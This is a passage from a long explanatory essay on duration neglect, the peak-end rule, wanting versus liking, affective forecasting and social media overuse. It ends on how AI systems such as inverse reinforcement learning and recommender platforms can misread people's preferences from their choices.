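All the students took their hands out as soon as they could, so they were not trying to show how tough they were. In their 1997 paper, Kahneman and colleagues report that the relief was more intense after the short trial than after the long one. The immediate aftermath therefore also favoured the short trial, which partly answers Read's objection.

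Most students seem to have made a factual mistake. On average, they rated the long trial as causing less discomfort overall, and even as less cold at its coldest. Although 17 of the 32 correctly said that it had lasted longer, they didn't use this information. After comparing the lengths of the two trials, one student muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

Other experiments suggest that people neglect duration mainly when they judge episodes one at a time. Carol Varey and Kahneman showed people series of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort. When people chose between a long and a short episode described side by side, nearly all picked the one with less pain.

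Practice doesn't seem to remove the error. In an experiment with unpleasant noises, people tended to prefer ten seconds at 78 decibels plus four more at 66 over the ten seconds alone, and this pattern didn't change over ten decisions. Rats may do something similar, since the fear they show after repeated electric shocks depends on the intensity of the shocks but not on their duration.

### Films and colonoscopies

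In the film experiment, people watched 16 plotless clips. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had a short version of about 45 seconds and a long one of about two minutes, and each viewer saw half the clips in each length. The average of a viewer's peak and final ratings correlated 0.77 with their overall judgement of the pleasant clips and 0.69 with their judgement of the unpleasant ones. Once the researchers took this average into account, duration had almost no correlation with the judgements (0.06 and −0.02).

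A viewer asked about "overall" pleasure might think the question was about the strongest feeling, so in a second study the researchers asked viewers to help choose clips for a videotape that would cause future audiences as little unpleasantness as possible. Duration should matter a great deal for that purpose, but it had no effect on how viewers ranked the clips.

Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern among colonoscopy patients in Toronto. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but duration was almost uncorrelated (r = 0.03) with how bad patients later said the procedure had been. One patient's procedure took about 8 minutes and ended while the pain was still severe. Another's took about 24 minutes and ended with less pain. The second patient suffered more pain in total, but the first remembered the procedure as worse.

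Doctors neglected duration too. Their opinion on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic was almost unrelated to how long the patient had been in pain. They hadn't felt the pain themselves, so people can neglect duration without having lived through the episode.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested whether a gentler ending would improve patients' memories of the procedure. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a standard colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three extra minutes. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than the earlier stages. The doctor opened the envelope with the patient's assignment only at the final stage, and the patients never learned which group they were in.

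| | Standard | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Discomfort remembered afterwards (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Patients who later had another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The improvement in memory is modest but statistically reliable. The difference in return rates is statistically reliable only when the researchers adjust for previous colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and what it found. The adjusted odds of returning were 41 per cent higher in the extended group, with a plausible range of 2 to 96 per cent. The trial is therefore good evidence that endings affect memory, but weak evidence that the changed memory affects what people do years later.

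The extended group also didn't clearly suffer more. Their procedures lasted only about a minute longer on average, and their average pain was 3.5, compared with 3.7 in the standard group. Multiplying pain by time gives about 97 point-minutes for the extended procedure and 99 for the standard one. The extra interval must have added some discomfort, but less than the chance differences between the groups. The cold-water experiment, in which each person had both trials, is much better evidence that people will choose the larger total of pain.

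### Peak and end, or just the average?

In the 682-patient trial, average pain predicted remembered discomfort better than either peak pain or final pain did (correlations of 0.56, 0.44 and 0.33), so people may judge an episode by something close to its average. An average also ignores duration, since ten minutes at a pain of 4 has the same average as an hour at 4.

The cold-water result doesn't clearly show whether people followed the peak-end rule or judged by average pain, because the average depends on how quickly the pain built up. If pain was constant at 8.5 in the first minute, the milder half-minute lowers the average to 7.8, so someone judging by the average would also choose the long trial. If pain instead rose steadily from zero to 8.5, the extra half-minute raises the average from 4.25 to about 5, and only the peak-end rule predicts choosing the long trial.

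Combining many studies hasn't separated the rules either. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis of 174 results, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found an average correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later judgements. They call this strong support for the peak-end rule, but the average of the whole experience predicted judgements about as well. The effect of duration was close to zero. The evidence is therefore stronger for duration neglect than for the special importance of peaks and endings.

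Peaks and endings do seem to help predict what people remember in some settings. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports that when people did a demanding mental task, their average, peak and final ratings each helped to predict how much effort and discomfort they remembered, but the total of their ratings during the task did not.

The rule is less accurate for ordinary days and small pleasures. Miron-Shatz (2009), in *Evaluating multiepisode events*, studied more than 2,400 people in the United States, France and Denmark. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* summarises this study and reports that the average of people's feelings, weighted by duration, best predicted how they rated a whole day, and that they largely ignored how the day ended. It also describes other research in which peaks and endings had less influence after three to seven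 weeks, as people relied more on general knowledge about the event.

An earlier study had found that adding a mediocre gift to a good one made people less satisfied than the good gift alone did. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, looked for this effect in three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97 and didn't find it in any age group.

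Researchers also disagree about whether memory causes duration neglect. Kahneman and colleagues think that people combine parts of an episode into one representative moment and judge the episode by their reaction to it. But Liersch and McKenzie (2008), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, point out that memory played no part in the original demonstration, in which people judged series of numbers. They found that showing the information as graphs eliminated the neglect. People may overlook duration unless something draws their attention to it.

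Another possibility is that people keep a running impression during the episode. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, showed people sequences of seven sums of money. Those who knew in advance that they would only have to recall the sums remembered 61 per cent of them. Others, who knew that they might have to either recall the sums or say what the sequence was worth, remembered 50 per cent. Apparently they had been evaluating the sequence as they went along, which interfered with their memory. The study used money rather than feelings, but someone who judged a painful episode by a running average would neglect its duration without forgetting anything.

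*Measuring Experienced Utility in the Context of Health Economic Evaluation* suggests that ratings of the peak and the end could give an accurate estimate of experienced utility, though it notes that they leave out less exciting parts of the experience. An estimate of total utility based on these ratings would be the same for an hour of pain as for a minute of it. It would be better, as Kahneman and colleagues suggest, to ask people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, and then combine the answers.

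Duration neglect could be most harmful when an experience mixes pleasure and pain. Suppose a drug gives ten minutes at +8 followed by three hours at −1. The total is 80 − 180 = −100 point-minutes, but the peak-end average is (8 − 1) / 2 = +3.5. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that duration neglect helps to explain why some addicted people don't regret their addiction. This is a guess, because all their experiments used short episodes that were either pleasant or unpleasant throughout. It also doesn't fit the clinic clients in Rome who kept using cocaine in settings where they remembered it as unpleasant.

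### Are memories what people should care about?

The experiments treat a choice as mistaken if it leads to more pain in total. Kahneman came to doubt that people want to maximise their total experienced utility. In a 2018 interview with *Haaretz*, which Mitrouchev quotes, he said that people "want to be satisfied with their life", and that this depends on what they remember and the story they tell about themselves. He still thought momentary happiness was important, but had concluded that most people weren't interested in it.

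Kahneman and Sugden had raised a similar possibility in 2005. A person could regard life as a growing collection of good and bad memories, more like a photograph album than a home movie, and the life with the greatest total utility might not produce the best album. Read gives the example of Vincent van Gogh, who, according to legend, struggled all his life without reward. He may have had a worse time than many people with unremarkable lives and still have preferred his own life to theirs.

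Mitrouchev goes further, arguing that if remembered utility is what matters, and people already choose what they remember as best, then their choices may be a good guide to their welfare. He cites a study of British households by Akay and colleagues, in which most people's decisions were consistent with maximising the wellbeing they reported. The study is weaker evidence than it seems that choices match what people feel at the time. A general report of one's wellbeing is partly a judgement of the past, and under Kahneman's theory choices should agree with such judgements anyway.

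Caring about memories doesn't make the cold-water choice a good one either. Total utility already includes the pleasure of looking back on an experience, as part of later moments. Satisfaction with one's life is a different goal, and another half-minute in cold water hardly contributes to it. Most of the students wrongly believed that the long trial had hurt less; they didn't say they were accepting extra pain for the sake of a better memory.

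A doctor who could give a patient a better memory of a procedure by prolonging it would face a conflict. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to remember the procedure more fondly. Yet patients who had experienced both the shorter and longer versions would probably choose to repeat the longer one. Both preferences are the patient's, so an observer who looks only at choices can't tell which one to follow.

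Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that doctors shouldn't prolong a procedure to improve how patients remember it without telling them, because patients would probably consider extra pain with no immediate medical benefit important to their decision. Telling them might destroy the effect, but this is unknown because the patients in the 682-person trial didn't know which procedure they were having. Pain relief at the worst moment is a simpler option, because it can improve both the experience and the memory.

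## How do the two distinctions fit together?

The students who chose the longer cold-water trial remembered it as milder than it was, whereas the rats that kept returning to the shock rod had been hurt by it just moments earlier. Both chose the worse experience, but a more accurate memory would have helped only the students. We can tell such cases apart by combining Berridge's distinction with Kahneman's.

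### "Wanting" is only part of decision utility

Berridge and Aldridge match "wanting" with one part of decision utility and "liking" with experienced utility. The economists Witt and Binder make the same distinction in *Disentangling motivational and experiential aspects of "utility"*. They argue that the distinction explains why people find it hard to compare options that differ in several ways, although economic theory assumes a single measure of utility.

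"Wanting" and decision utility match only loosely, because a choice can also reflect a plan, a habit or a duty, as Ana's decision to go to the party might. "Wanting" can also be strong without determining the choice. Suppose a dieter smells fresh bread, feels drawn to it and walks past. Walking past had a higher decision utility than buying the bread, and a record of purchases alone would not show that the dieter "wanted" it.

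"Liking" can be unconscious, while experienced utility is always felt. "Liking" is also an immediate reaction, while most of the outcomes people choose between take time. A dinner with an old friend may last three hours and include good food, an awkward silence and some worry about the bill. "Liking" for the food is a small part of that. Badiani and colleagues note that Berridge's terms refer to core processes, whereas Kahneman's are broader and include thinking as well as emotion. Even a perfect record of someone's "liking" would therefore not give the total utility of the dinner, and any "liking" the person didn't feel would add nothing to that total.

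Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking has no counterpart to predicted or remembered utility. Kahneman's scheme includes both, so we can use it to find where an error arose between memory and choice.

### Four reasons for choosing what one enjoys less

Usually the kinds of utility agree. When people choose the less enjoyable of two options, there are four possible reasons.

Each letter in the table below stands for how much higher the chosen option scores than the alternative on one measure: remembered utility (R), predicted utility (P), decision utility (D), experienced utility (E), or how much the person wants it on reflection, in the ordinary sense of wanting (C). D is always positive because the person chose the option, and E is always negative because the alternative would have felt better.

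| Reason | What marks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misremembering | R > 0 > E | The students repeat the longer cold-water trial |
| Mispredicting | P > 0 > E, without a false memory | A couple choose their first cruise over a walking holiday, and it bores them |
| "Wanting" beyond what one predicts | D > 0 > P, and C < 0 | A man who has given up smoking sees a lighter and smokes, though he expects to enjoy the evening less for it |
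| Knowingly preferring something other than enjoyment | D > 0 > P, and C > 0 | A woman gives up a day at the beach to help her brother move house |

Berridge and Aldridge describe cases like the smoker's simply as decision utility above predicted utility. They don't need C, because they discuss only decisions that people make purely for enjoyment. When people choose for other reasons, as the woman who helps her brother does, decision utility can also be above predicted utility, yet few people would call her irrational. To tell her from the smoker, we have to know whether each of them would stand by the choice on reflection, and we can't learn that from either Berridge's distinction or Kahneman's.

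The table uses differences between options because choices show only how options compare. We can find out that a man smoked even though he expected to enjoy the evening more if he didn't, but we can't work out from his behaviour that the cigarette had a decision utility of 7 and compare that with a predicted utility of 4. Looking for choices that go against expected enjoyment misses milder cases, in which the urge exceeds the expected pleasure but the person would have chosen the same thing anyway.

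### When is a choice strongly irrational?

Berridge and Aldridge call a choice strongly irrational when its decision utility exceeds its predicted utility, so that people pursue a thing more than their own expectation of enjoying it would justify. On this definition, people are not irrational just because their preferences change from day to day, they have unusual tastes, or they dislike something they chose. The couple who expected to love the cruise were right to book it, given what they believed, and their boredom shows only that their expectation was wrong.

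One of their examples is that some crack cocaine users search the kitchen floor for white crumbs that look like the drug, even when they know the crumbs are sugar. If the users really know this, a false expectation of pleasure can't explain the search. But the example is an informal observation, and a user might half hope that one of the crumbs is real.

The main alternative explanation is that a cue briefly changes what people expect. For a few seconds after seeing the lighter, the man may expect the cigarette to be wonderful. His predicted utility would then have risen along with his decision utility, and his lapse would be a misprediction like the couple's. Berridge and Aldridge take this possibility seriously and admit that they can't settle the question for rats. They add that asking addicted people might not help, because people often explain their choices by what they already believe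 about themselves.

One of their two arguments against it comes from the rats on amphetamine, which pressed much harder only while the sugar cue was present. This result rules out a lasting false expectation, but not one that comes and goes with the cue.

The other argument uses the recordings from the ventral pallidum, where amphetamine strengthened the neurons' response to the late cue for sugar but not to the early one. Berridge and Aldridge reason that the early cue carries the most predicted utility, because the rat can predict everything that follows from it, and that the late cue carries the most decision utility. However, predicted utility is how pleasant the rat expects the sugar to be, which is different from how much the rat can predict from a cue. A rat could expect extra-sweet sugar most vividly in the last second before it arrives. Berridge and Aldridge themselves say that the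 evidence falls a little short of final proof.

It matters in practice which explanation is right, because better information can help someone who mispredicts but would do little for a smoker who already expects the cigarette to disappoint him.

### How badly do people predict their feelings?

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson study affective forecasting, which means predicting one's own feelings. They introduced the word "miswanting" for wanting things that one doesn't end up liking. In many of their studies, people correctly predicted whether an event would feel good or bad but overestimated how strongly or for how long it would affect them.

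In a 1998 study, Gilbert, Wilson and their colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be after a decision on tenure, a permanent university post. The professors expected to be much less happy over the next five years if they were refused tenure than if they got it. Yet former assistant professors who had failed to get tenure in the past five years were not reliably less happy than those who had succeeded. Gilbert and Wilson's explanation is that people focus on the event, forget what else will be happening in their lives, and underestimate how well they will come to terms with bad news.

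Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the apparent error comes from how researchers ask the question. Participants tend to predict how they will feel when they think about the event, but the researchers later ask how they feel in general, when the event may be far from their minds. When Levine and colleagues asked people about an election result and an exam grade, people accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the event itself, and overestimated only how they would feel in general. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that their critics had overlooked many relevant studies and that the bias was real.

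Levine's objection is strong for studies that changed the question between the prediction and the report. But a person deciding whether to take a job needs to know how life will feel in general, including the hours when they aren't thinking about the job. If they answer that question by imagining how they will feel when they think about the job, they may choose badly even though they have predicted that feeling accurately.

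But exaggeration alone doesn't lead to bad choices. Suppose Ana expects the party to be worth +8 and the concert +6, but they would really be worth +4 and +3. She overestimates both by a factor of two and still chooses the better evening. She goes wrong only if her errors differ enough to change the order, for example if the party would really be worth +3 and the concert +5. The average size of the bias, which is what Gilbert, Wilson and their critics mainly dispute, is therefore a poor guide to how often people pick the wrong option.

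Some mispredictions are easy to reduce. In a 2009 experiment by Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a man. Those who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him predicted more accurately than those who had seen his photograph and read his profile. Most of the women thought the profile would be the better guide.

### Choosing something other than happiness

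Errors of prediction don't matter if we compare what people choose with what they expect would make them happier or more satisfied. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) did this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* with 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative national sample reached by telephone, and students at Cornell University. The researchers described pairs of options, such as a job that pays $80,000 and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and one that pays $140,000 and allows six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied.

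The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average, but agreement varied a great deal with the choice.

| First option or second option | Answers agree | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income (Denver) | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Sleep or income (national) | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Sleep or income (students) | 75% | 23% | 1% |
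| Following an interest or a practical career (students) | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| Concert or duty (Denver) | 81% | 7% | 12% |
| Apple or orange (students) | 95% | 3% | 2% |

The figures for students leave out those who expected no difference in happiness. Benjamin and colleagues included the fruit scenario as a check, since only enjoyment should matter there. The few disagreements between choice and predicted happiness in that scenario were evenly balanced, as they would be if people had answered carelessly. Disagreements about sleep and careers ran almost entirely one way, so something other than carelessness must have caused them. In all seven scenarios that offered more money in exchange for something else, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

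The students also said how each option would affect 11 other aspects of life. Their own expected happiness explained 38 per cent of the variation in their choices, the 11 other aspects alone explained 21 per cent, and all 12 together explained 41 per cent. Happiness was therefore by far the best single predictor. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status also mattered, and they mattered more in major decisions. In the career scenario, expected happiness alone explained only 24 per cent of the variation, and adding the other aspects raised this to 37 per cent.

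These results fit the fourth reason in the earlier table, that people knowingly prefer something other than enjoyment. Only 7 per cent of the students said that any mismatch between their answers was a mistake, although 23 per cent thought they might regret it. Many said they were weighing their own happiness against that of their family and friends, or against long-term success. In a small additional test, students compared a world in which women have gained political and economic freedoms with one in which they haven't. Among the students who didn't choose the world they expected to be happier in, more chose the world with the freedoms than the one without.

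A weak will could produce the same mismatch, so Benjamin and colleagues also asked people which option they would *want* themselves to choose. In 28 per cent of cases, the answer differed from what they thought they would actually choose. The concert may be an example, since more people chose it while thinking the duty would make them happier than chose the duty while thinking the concert would. But purpose, family and the rest still helped to explain the choices when the researchers excluded every case where the two answers differed, so temptation accounts for only some of the mismatches.

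The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues interpret similar results as evidence that people make mistakes. They think people give too much weight to things they can count, such as salary, and too little to how they will feel. The students' judgment is some evidence against this, although people tend to defend answers they have just given. Benjamin and colleagues don't take a position on whether choices or forecasts of happiness better reveal what people prefer.

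Their figures probably overstate the gap a little, because respondents who hear two similar questions may think the researcher expects different answers. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average difference between choice and happiness fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. The choices were also imaginary, and the questions were mostly about happiness or satisfaction with life, not enjoyment from moment to moment. In Denver, asking about satisfaction with life produced fewer mismatches (11 per cent) than asking about happiness (17 per cent). So how often people seem to prefer something other than happiness depends partly on how broadly researchers define happiness.

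### Do people use their phones more than they want to?

Social media is a good test of the four reasons because people use it for hours a day and often say that they shouldn't. It has also reached the courts, and Brookings (2026) reports that the March 2026 decision in K.G.M. v. Meta held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something today increases demand for it tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps.

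To test for habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. The group used the apps 56 minutes less per day, a fall of 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes less per day in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less per day in the three weeks after that.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits that were hard to override. They weren't paid to set limits, but 78 per cent set ones strict enough to affect them and kept them until the last weeks of the study. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. On average they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they were already doing what they wanted.

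A simplified version of the researchers' model shows how the two forces combine. Let x be the time spent on the apps. Someone planning ahead chooses x to maximise u(x), but when the moment comes, they act as if they were maximising

u(x) + γx,

where γ (gamma) is the strength of temptation. If u(x) = ax − (b/2)x², the planned time is a/b and the actual time is (a + γ)/b, so temptation adds γ/b. Habit then makes the excess grow, because the extra use today raises a in later periods. Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits removed all temptation, and estimate that without habit its effect would be the 22 minutes a day that the limits saved. With habit it becomes 48 minutes, or 31 per cent of all use.

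The γ in this model looks like "wanting" beyond predicted utility, since it is an extra pull that appears at the moment of choice. But u(x) represents what people would choose in advance, not what they expect to enjoy. Someone who planned to stop watching videos at eleven may correctly expect to enjoy another half-hour, and may only regret the lost sleep. Whether decision utility exceeds predicted utility then depends on whether the prediction covers just the half-hour or also the next morning. The experiment is good evidence that many people act against their own plans, but weaker evidence that they pursue something they don't expect to enjoy.

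The pull also seems modest for many users. If $2.50 an hour was enough to remove 39 per cent of use, people can't have valued much of that time very highly. By contrast, the addicted people described earlier overcame many obstacles to get a drug. Much phone use may be closer to Guthrie's absent-minded cigarette than to craving. Participants differed widely, though, with 42 per cent saying that they used their phone the right amount and 19 per cent thinking that it made their lives worse.

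Mistaken predictions explain little of the excess use. Participants without payments or limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent. People in the paid group also predicted correctly that their use would stay lower after the payments ended, so they knew about the habit. Yet they mostly didn't act on this knowledge. Cutting down in the three weeks before the payments began would have made the money easier to earn, but they cut down at most 12 per cent as much as a fully forward-looking person would have. The researchers didn't ask people to predict how much they would enjoy the apps, so we can't tell from the study whether they mispredicted their enjoyment.

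Using the apps less did not reliably make people happier, more satisfied with life, less anxious or less depressed. The payments did improve an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread), mainly because people concentrated better and felt less distracted. The limits improved it by 0.04, which could be chance. The study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, so the feature might achieve less if it simply appeared in a phone's menu.

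### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, measured how people feel when they stop using a platform altogether. Before the 2020 American election, 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users agreed to deactivate their accounts for $25 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 27 per cent to stay away for six weeks and the rest for only one, then asked everyone how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

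Staying off Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they tested. For comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from staying off Instagram (0.111), but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs confirming.

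These are the effects of replacing one app with others rather than of using the phone less. Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that about three-quarters of the time freed by leaving Facebook, and all the time freed by leaving Instagram, went to other apps. Fewer than 1% of the people invited took part, and the researchers excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave. People who get the most out of the platforms may therefore be missing from the results.

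On average, then, the participants had been using something that left them feeling very slightly worse than the alternatives did. Any of the four reasons could produce this small gap between decision utility and experienced utility. Some users may remember an amusing video and forget the dull half-hour around it. Others may expect news from friends and find advertisements, or open the app because a notification lit up the screen. A parent may stay on Facebook for the school's announcements without expecting to enjoy it. The researchers didn't ask participants beforehand how they expected to feel without the platform, so the results can't separate these cases. The average also combines people who were better off without the platform with others who may have missed it.

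Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people, as they open an app, how much they expect to enjoy the next ten minutes and how much they would enjoy doing something else. They could then beep people during those minutes to ask how they feel, and ask them the next day how they remember the session and whether they are glad they spent the time that way. High expectations followed by boredom would point to misprediction, or to misremembering if the same people recalled earlier dull sessions as fun. People who opened the app expecting little enjoyment would be acting either on an urge or for some other purpose, and whether they were glad afterwards would help to show which.

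## What does an AI learn about people from their choices?

A researcher can ask someone why they opened an app, but a machine that learns from behaviour usually has only the record that they opened it. It can estimate decision utility from that record, but even an accurate estimate can be a poor guide to what the person enjoys, as with the amnesic's two toasters.

### A book, a feed and a notification

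Most inverse reinforcement learning now uses the noisy-choice rule from the first section, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its utility.

Suppose Ben spends each evening either reading a novel or scrolling through a feed of short videos. He enjoys the novel 2 units more. On some evenings, a phone notification adds 2.85 units of pull to the feed without making it any more enjoyable.

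| | No notification | Notification |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of the feed minus the book | −2 | −2 |
| Extra pull of the feed | 0 | 2.85 |
| Decision utility of the feed minus the book | −2 | +0.85 |
| Chance that Ben chooses the feed | 12% | 70% |
| What the machine infers | He prefers the book by 2 | He prefers the feed by 0.85 |

The 70 per cent comes from exp(0.85) = 2.34, which gives 2.34 / (1 + 2.34) = 0.70. Both inferences are right about decision utility, but only the first is right about enjoyment.

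A machine with no record of the notifications would pool all the evenings. If Ben got a notification on fewer than about two evenings in three, he would mostly read, and the machine would infer that he preferred the book. If he got them more often, it would infer that he preferred the feed.

Watching Ben for longer wouldn't correct this. The rule treats departures from the best option as random slips, which would cancel out over many evenings, but the notification always pushes him the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that repeated mistakes of this kind cause errors in any method that assumes noisy rationality.

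### Why choices alone can't settle it

If the machine also recorded the notifications, it would predict Ben's evenings very well, but it still couldn't determine why he behaves as he does. The notification may only add pull, or Ben may learn from it that his friends have posted something, and the feed really is 2.85 units more enjoyable on those evenings. He would make exactly the same choices in both cases.

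Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function, which defines what is good for them, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all their biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. They assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Whatever the machine then does on the person's behalf, it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

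Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- Nothing matters to Ben, and he just happens to act as he does.
- Whatever Ben does is exactly what is best for him.
- Whatever Ben does is exactly what is worst for him, and he always aims for the worst.

Favouring simpler explanations also doesn't help an AI tell a sensible explanation from its opposite, because the two descriptions are about equally long. Someone who enjoys the book more and tends to choose what he enjoys would behave just like someone who enjoys the feed more and tends to choose what he doesn't enjoy.

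A realistic account of Ben would be longer than any of these, because it would have to specify how strong each of his biases is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann support this conjecture with informal arguments.

We don't believe that Ben aims for the worst, because we already hold assumptions about people that we didn't learn from his choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think that a machine needs some too. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out machines learning what people like. In practice, the hard cases are those with two believable explanations, such as that a notification adds pull or that it brings good news.

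The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that we need introspection and discussion as well as observed choices to know what someone prefers. *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies this to recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products to show each person. One of its examples is a viewer who watched a video only because it was eye-catching and has no preference for others like it.

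### What would separate the explanations?

Several kinds of extra evidence would help with Ben, though each depends on an assumption of its own.

| Extra evidence | What would suggest extra pull | What the machine must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Send notifications at random, with no news in them | Ben still opens the feed more often after one | An empty notification doesn't make the feed more enjoyable |
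| Compare evenings when he is tired and rested | He opens the feed more often when tired | He enjoys the feed and the book as much when tired |
| Let him choose in the morning for the evening | He chooses the book | He correctly foresees how both would feel |
| Ask him the next day how the evening was | He rates feed evenings below book evenings, with or without a notification | He remembers and reports his enjoyment accurately |

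Bodily state is the least reliable of these, because it often changes wanting and liking together. The rats that were short of sodium approached the salt lever, and they also "liked" the salt when it came.

Later reports are the most direct evidence of what someone enjoyed. Suppose Ben rates book evenings at 6 and feed evenings at 4, whether or not he got a notification. If the ratings are accurate, the feed is 2 units less enjoyable than the book, and the other 2.85 units are pull. If he instead rates the feed at 6.85 on evenings with a notification, he enjoyed something the notification brought him.

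Another approach is to build a particular bias into the model. Armstrong and Mindermann describe programs that infer a person's preferences together with a tendency to plan too few steps ahead or to overvalue the present. This works only if the researchers have chosen the right bias. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like. Someone new to horror films may watch several before discovering that they hate them, so a machine that assumes they knew their taste from the start will get it wrong.

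### When longer visits mean less utility

Even a platform run only to please its users could misjudge what they want by relying on their behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad instead, the host could safely refill it.

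Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 reacts impulsively to whatever is on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model counts its preferences as the user's real ones. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
- q, the span, is the chance after each item that system 2 is still interested.
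- p, the moreishness, is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes straight on to the next one.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the user sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), and each brings a net gain of v − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook system 1. The expected number of extra items is p + p² + … = p/(1 − p). These are worth nothing to system 2, so each costs W in lost time. Adding the phases gives

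expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Raising p makes the visit longer and its utility lower. Raising q makes both larger, as long as v is greater than W. With v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
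| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Visits in the second and third rows have the same average length, but those in one row are worth three times as much as those in the other. A platform that saw only the increase from five items to nine couldn't tell whether it had made its users better or worse off. In the last row, a visit would be worth less than nothing, so the user stays away. A platform that gradually made its content more moreish would see visits grow longer until users suddenly quit.

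Moreishness isn't always harmful, because gripping content may also be better. If each item's value rises with moreishness as v = 3 + p, utility is highest when p is about 0.55. Visits are longest when p is about 0.94, but by then their utility has fallen to zero.

Visits can also become longer and worse without temptation. Suppose a platform replaces a short, clear tutorial with a slow series, so that q rises to 0.9 and v falls to 1.5. With p at zero, the average visit grows from 5 items to 10, and its utility falls from 10 to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the most useful, it must either be more moreish than the most useful content or, as here, have a longer span and lower value.

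They also suggest ways for a platform to find out which kind of content it has. It could ask people how much they meant to watch. If they meant to watch five items and watched nine, the four extra items imply that p is 0.8. It could also ask how satisfied they were after each visit, because when p is greater than q, satisfaction must fall with length once visits are long enough. Finally, it could track how often people return, since they may stay a long time when they come but choose to come less often.

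The model makes its own normative assumption, that system 2 is right. It also assumes that people can predict how much a visit will be worth to them. The phone users in the previous section provide some support for this second assumption, though they were predicting time rather than value.

Moreishness doesn't correspond exactly to "wanting" either. An item could keep system 1 engaged because it creates a strong urge for more or because it is fun. Someone watching videos at one in the morning may be enjoying every one, yet the model assigns those videos no value because system 2 would rather be asleep.

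### Reading "wanting" from video games

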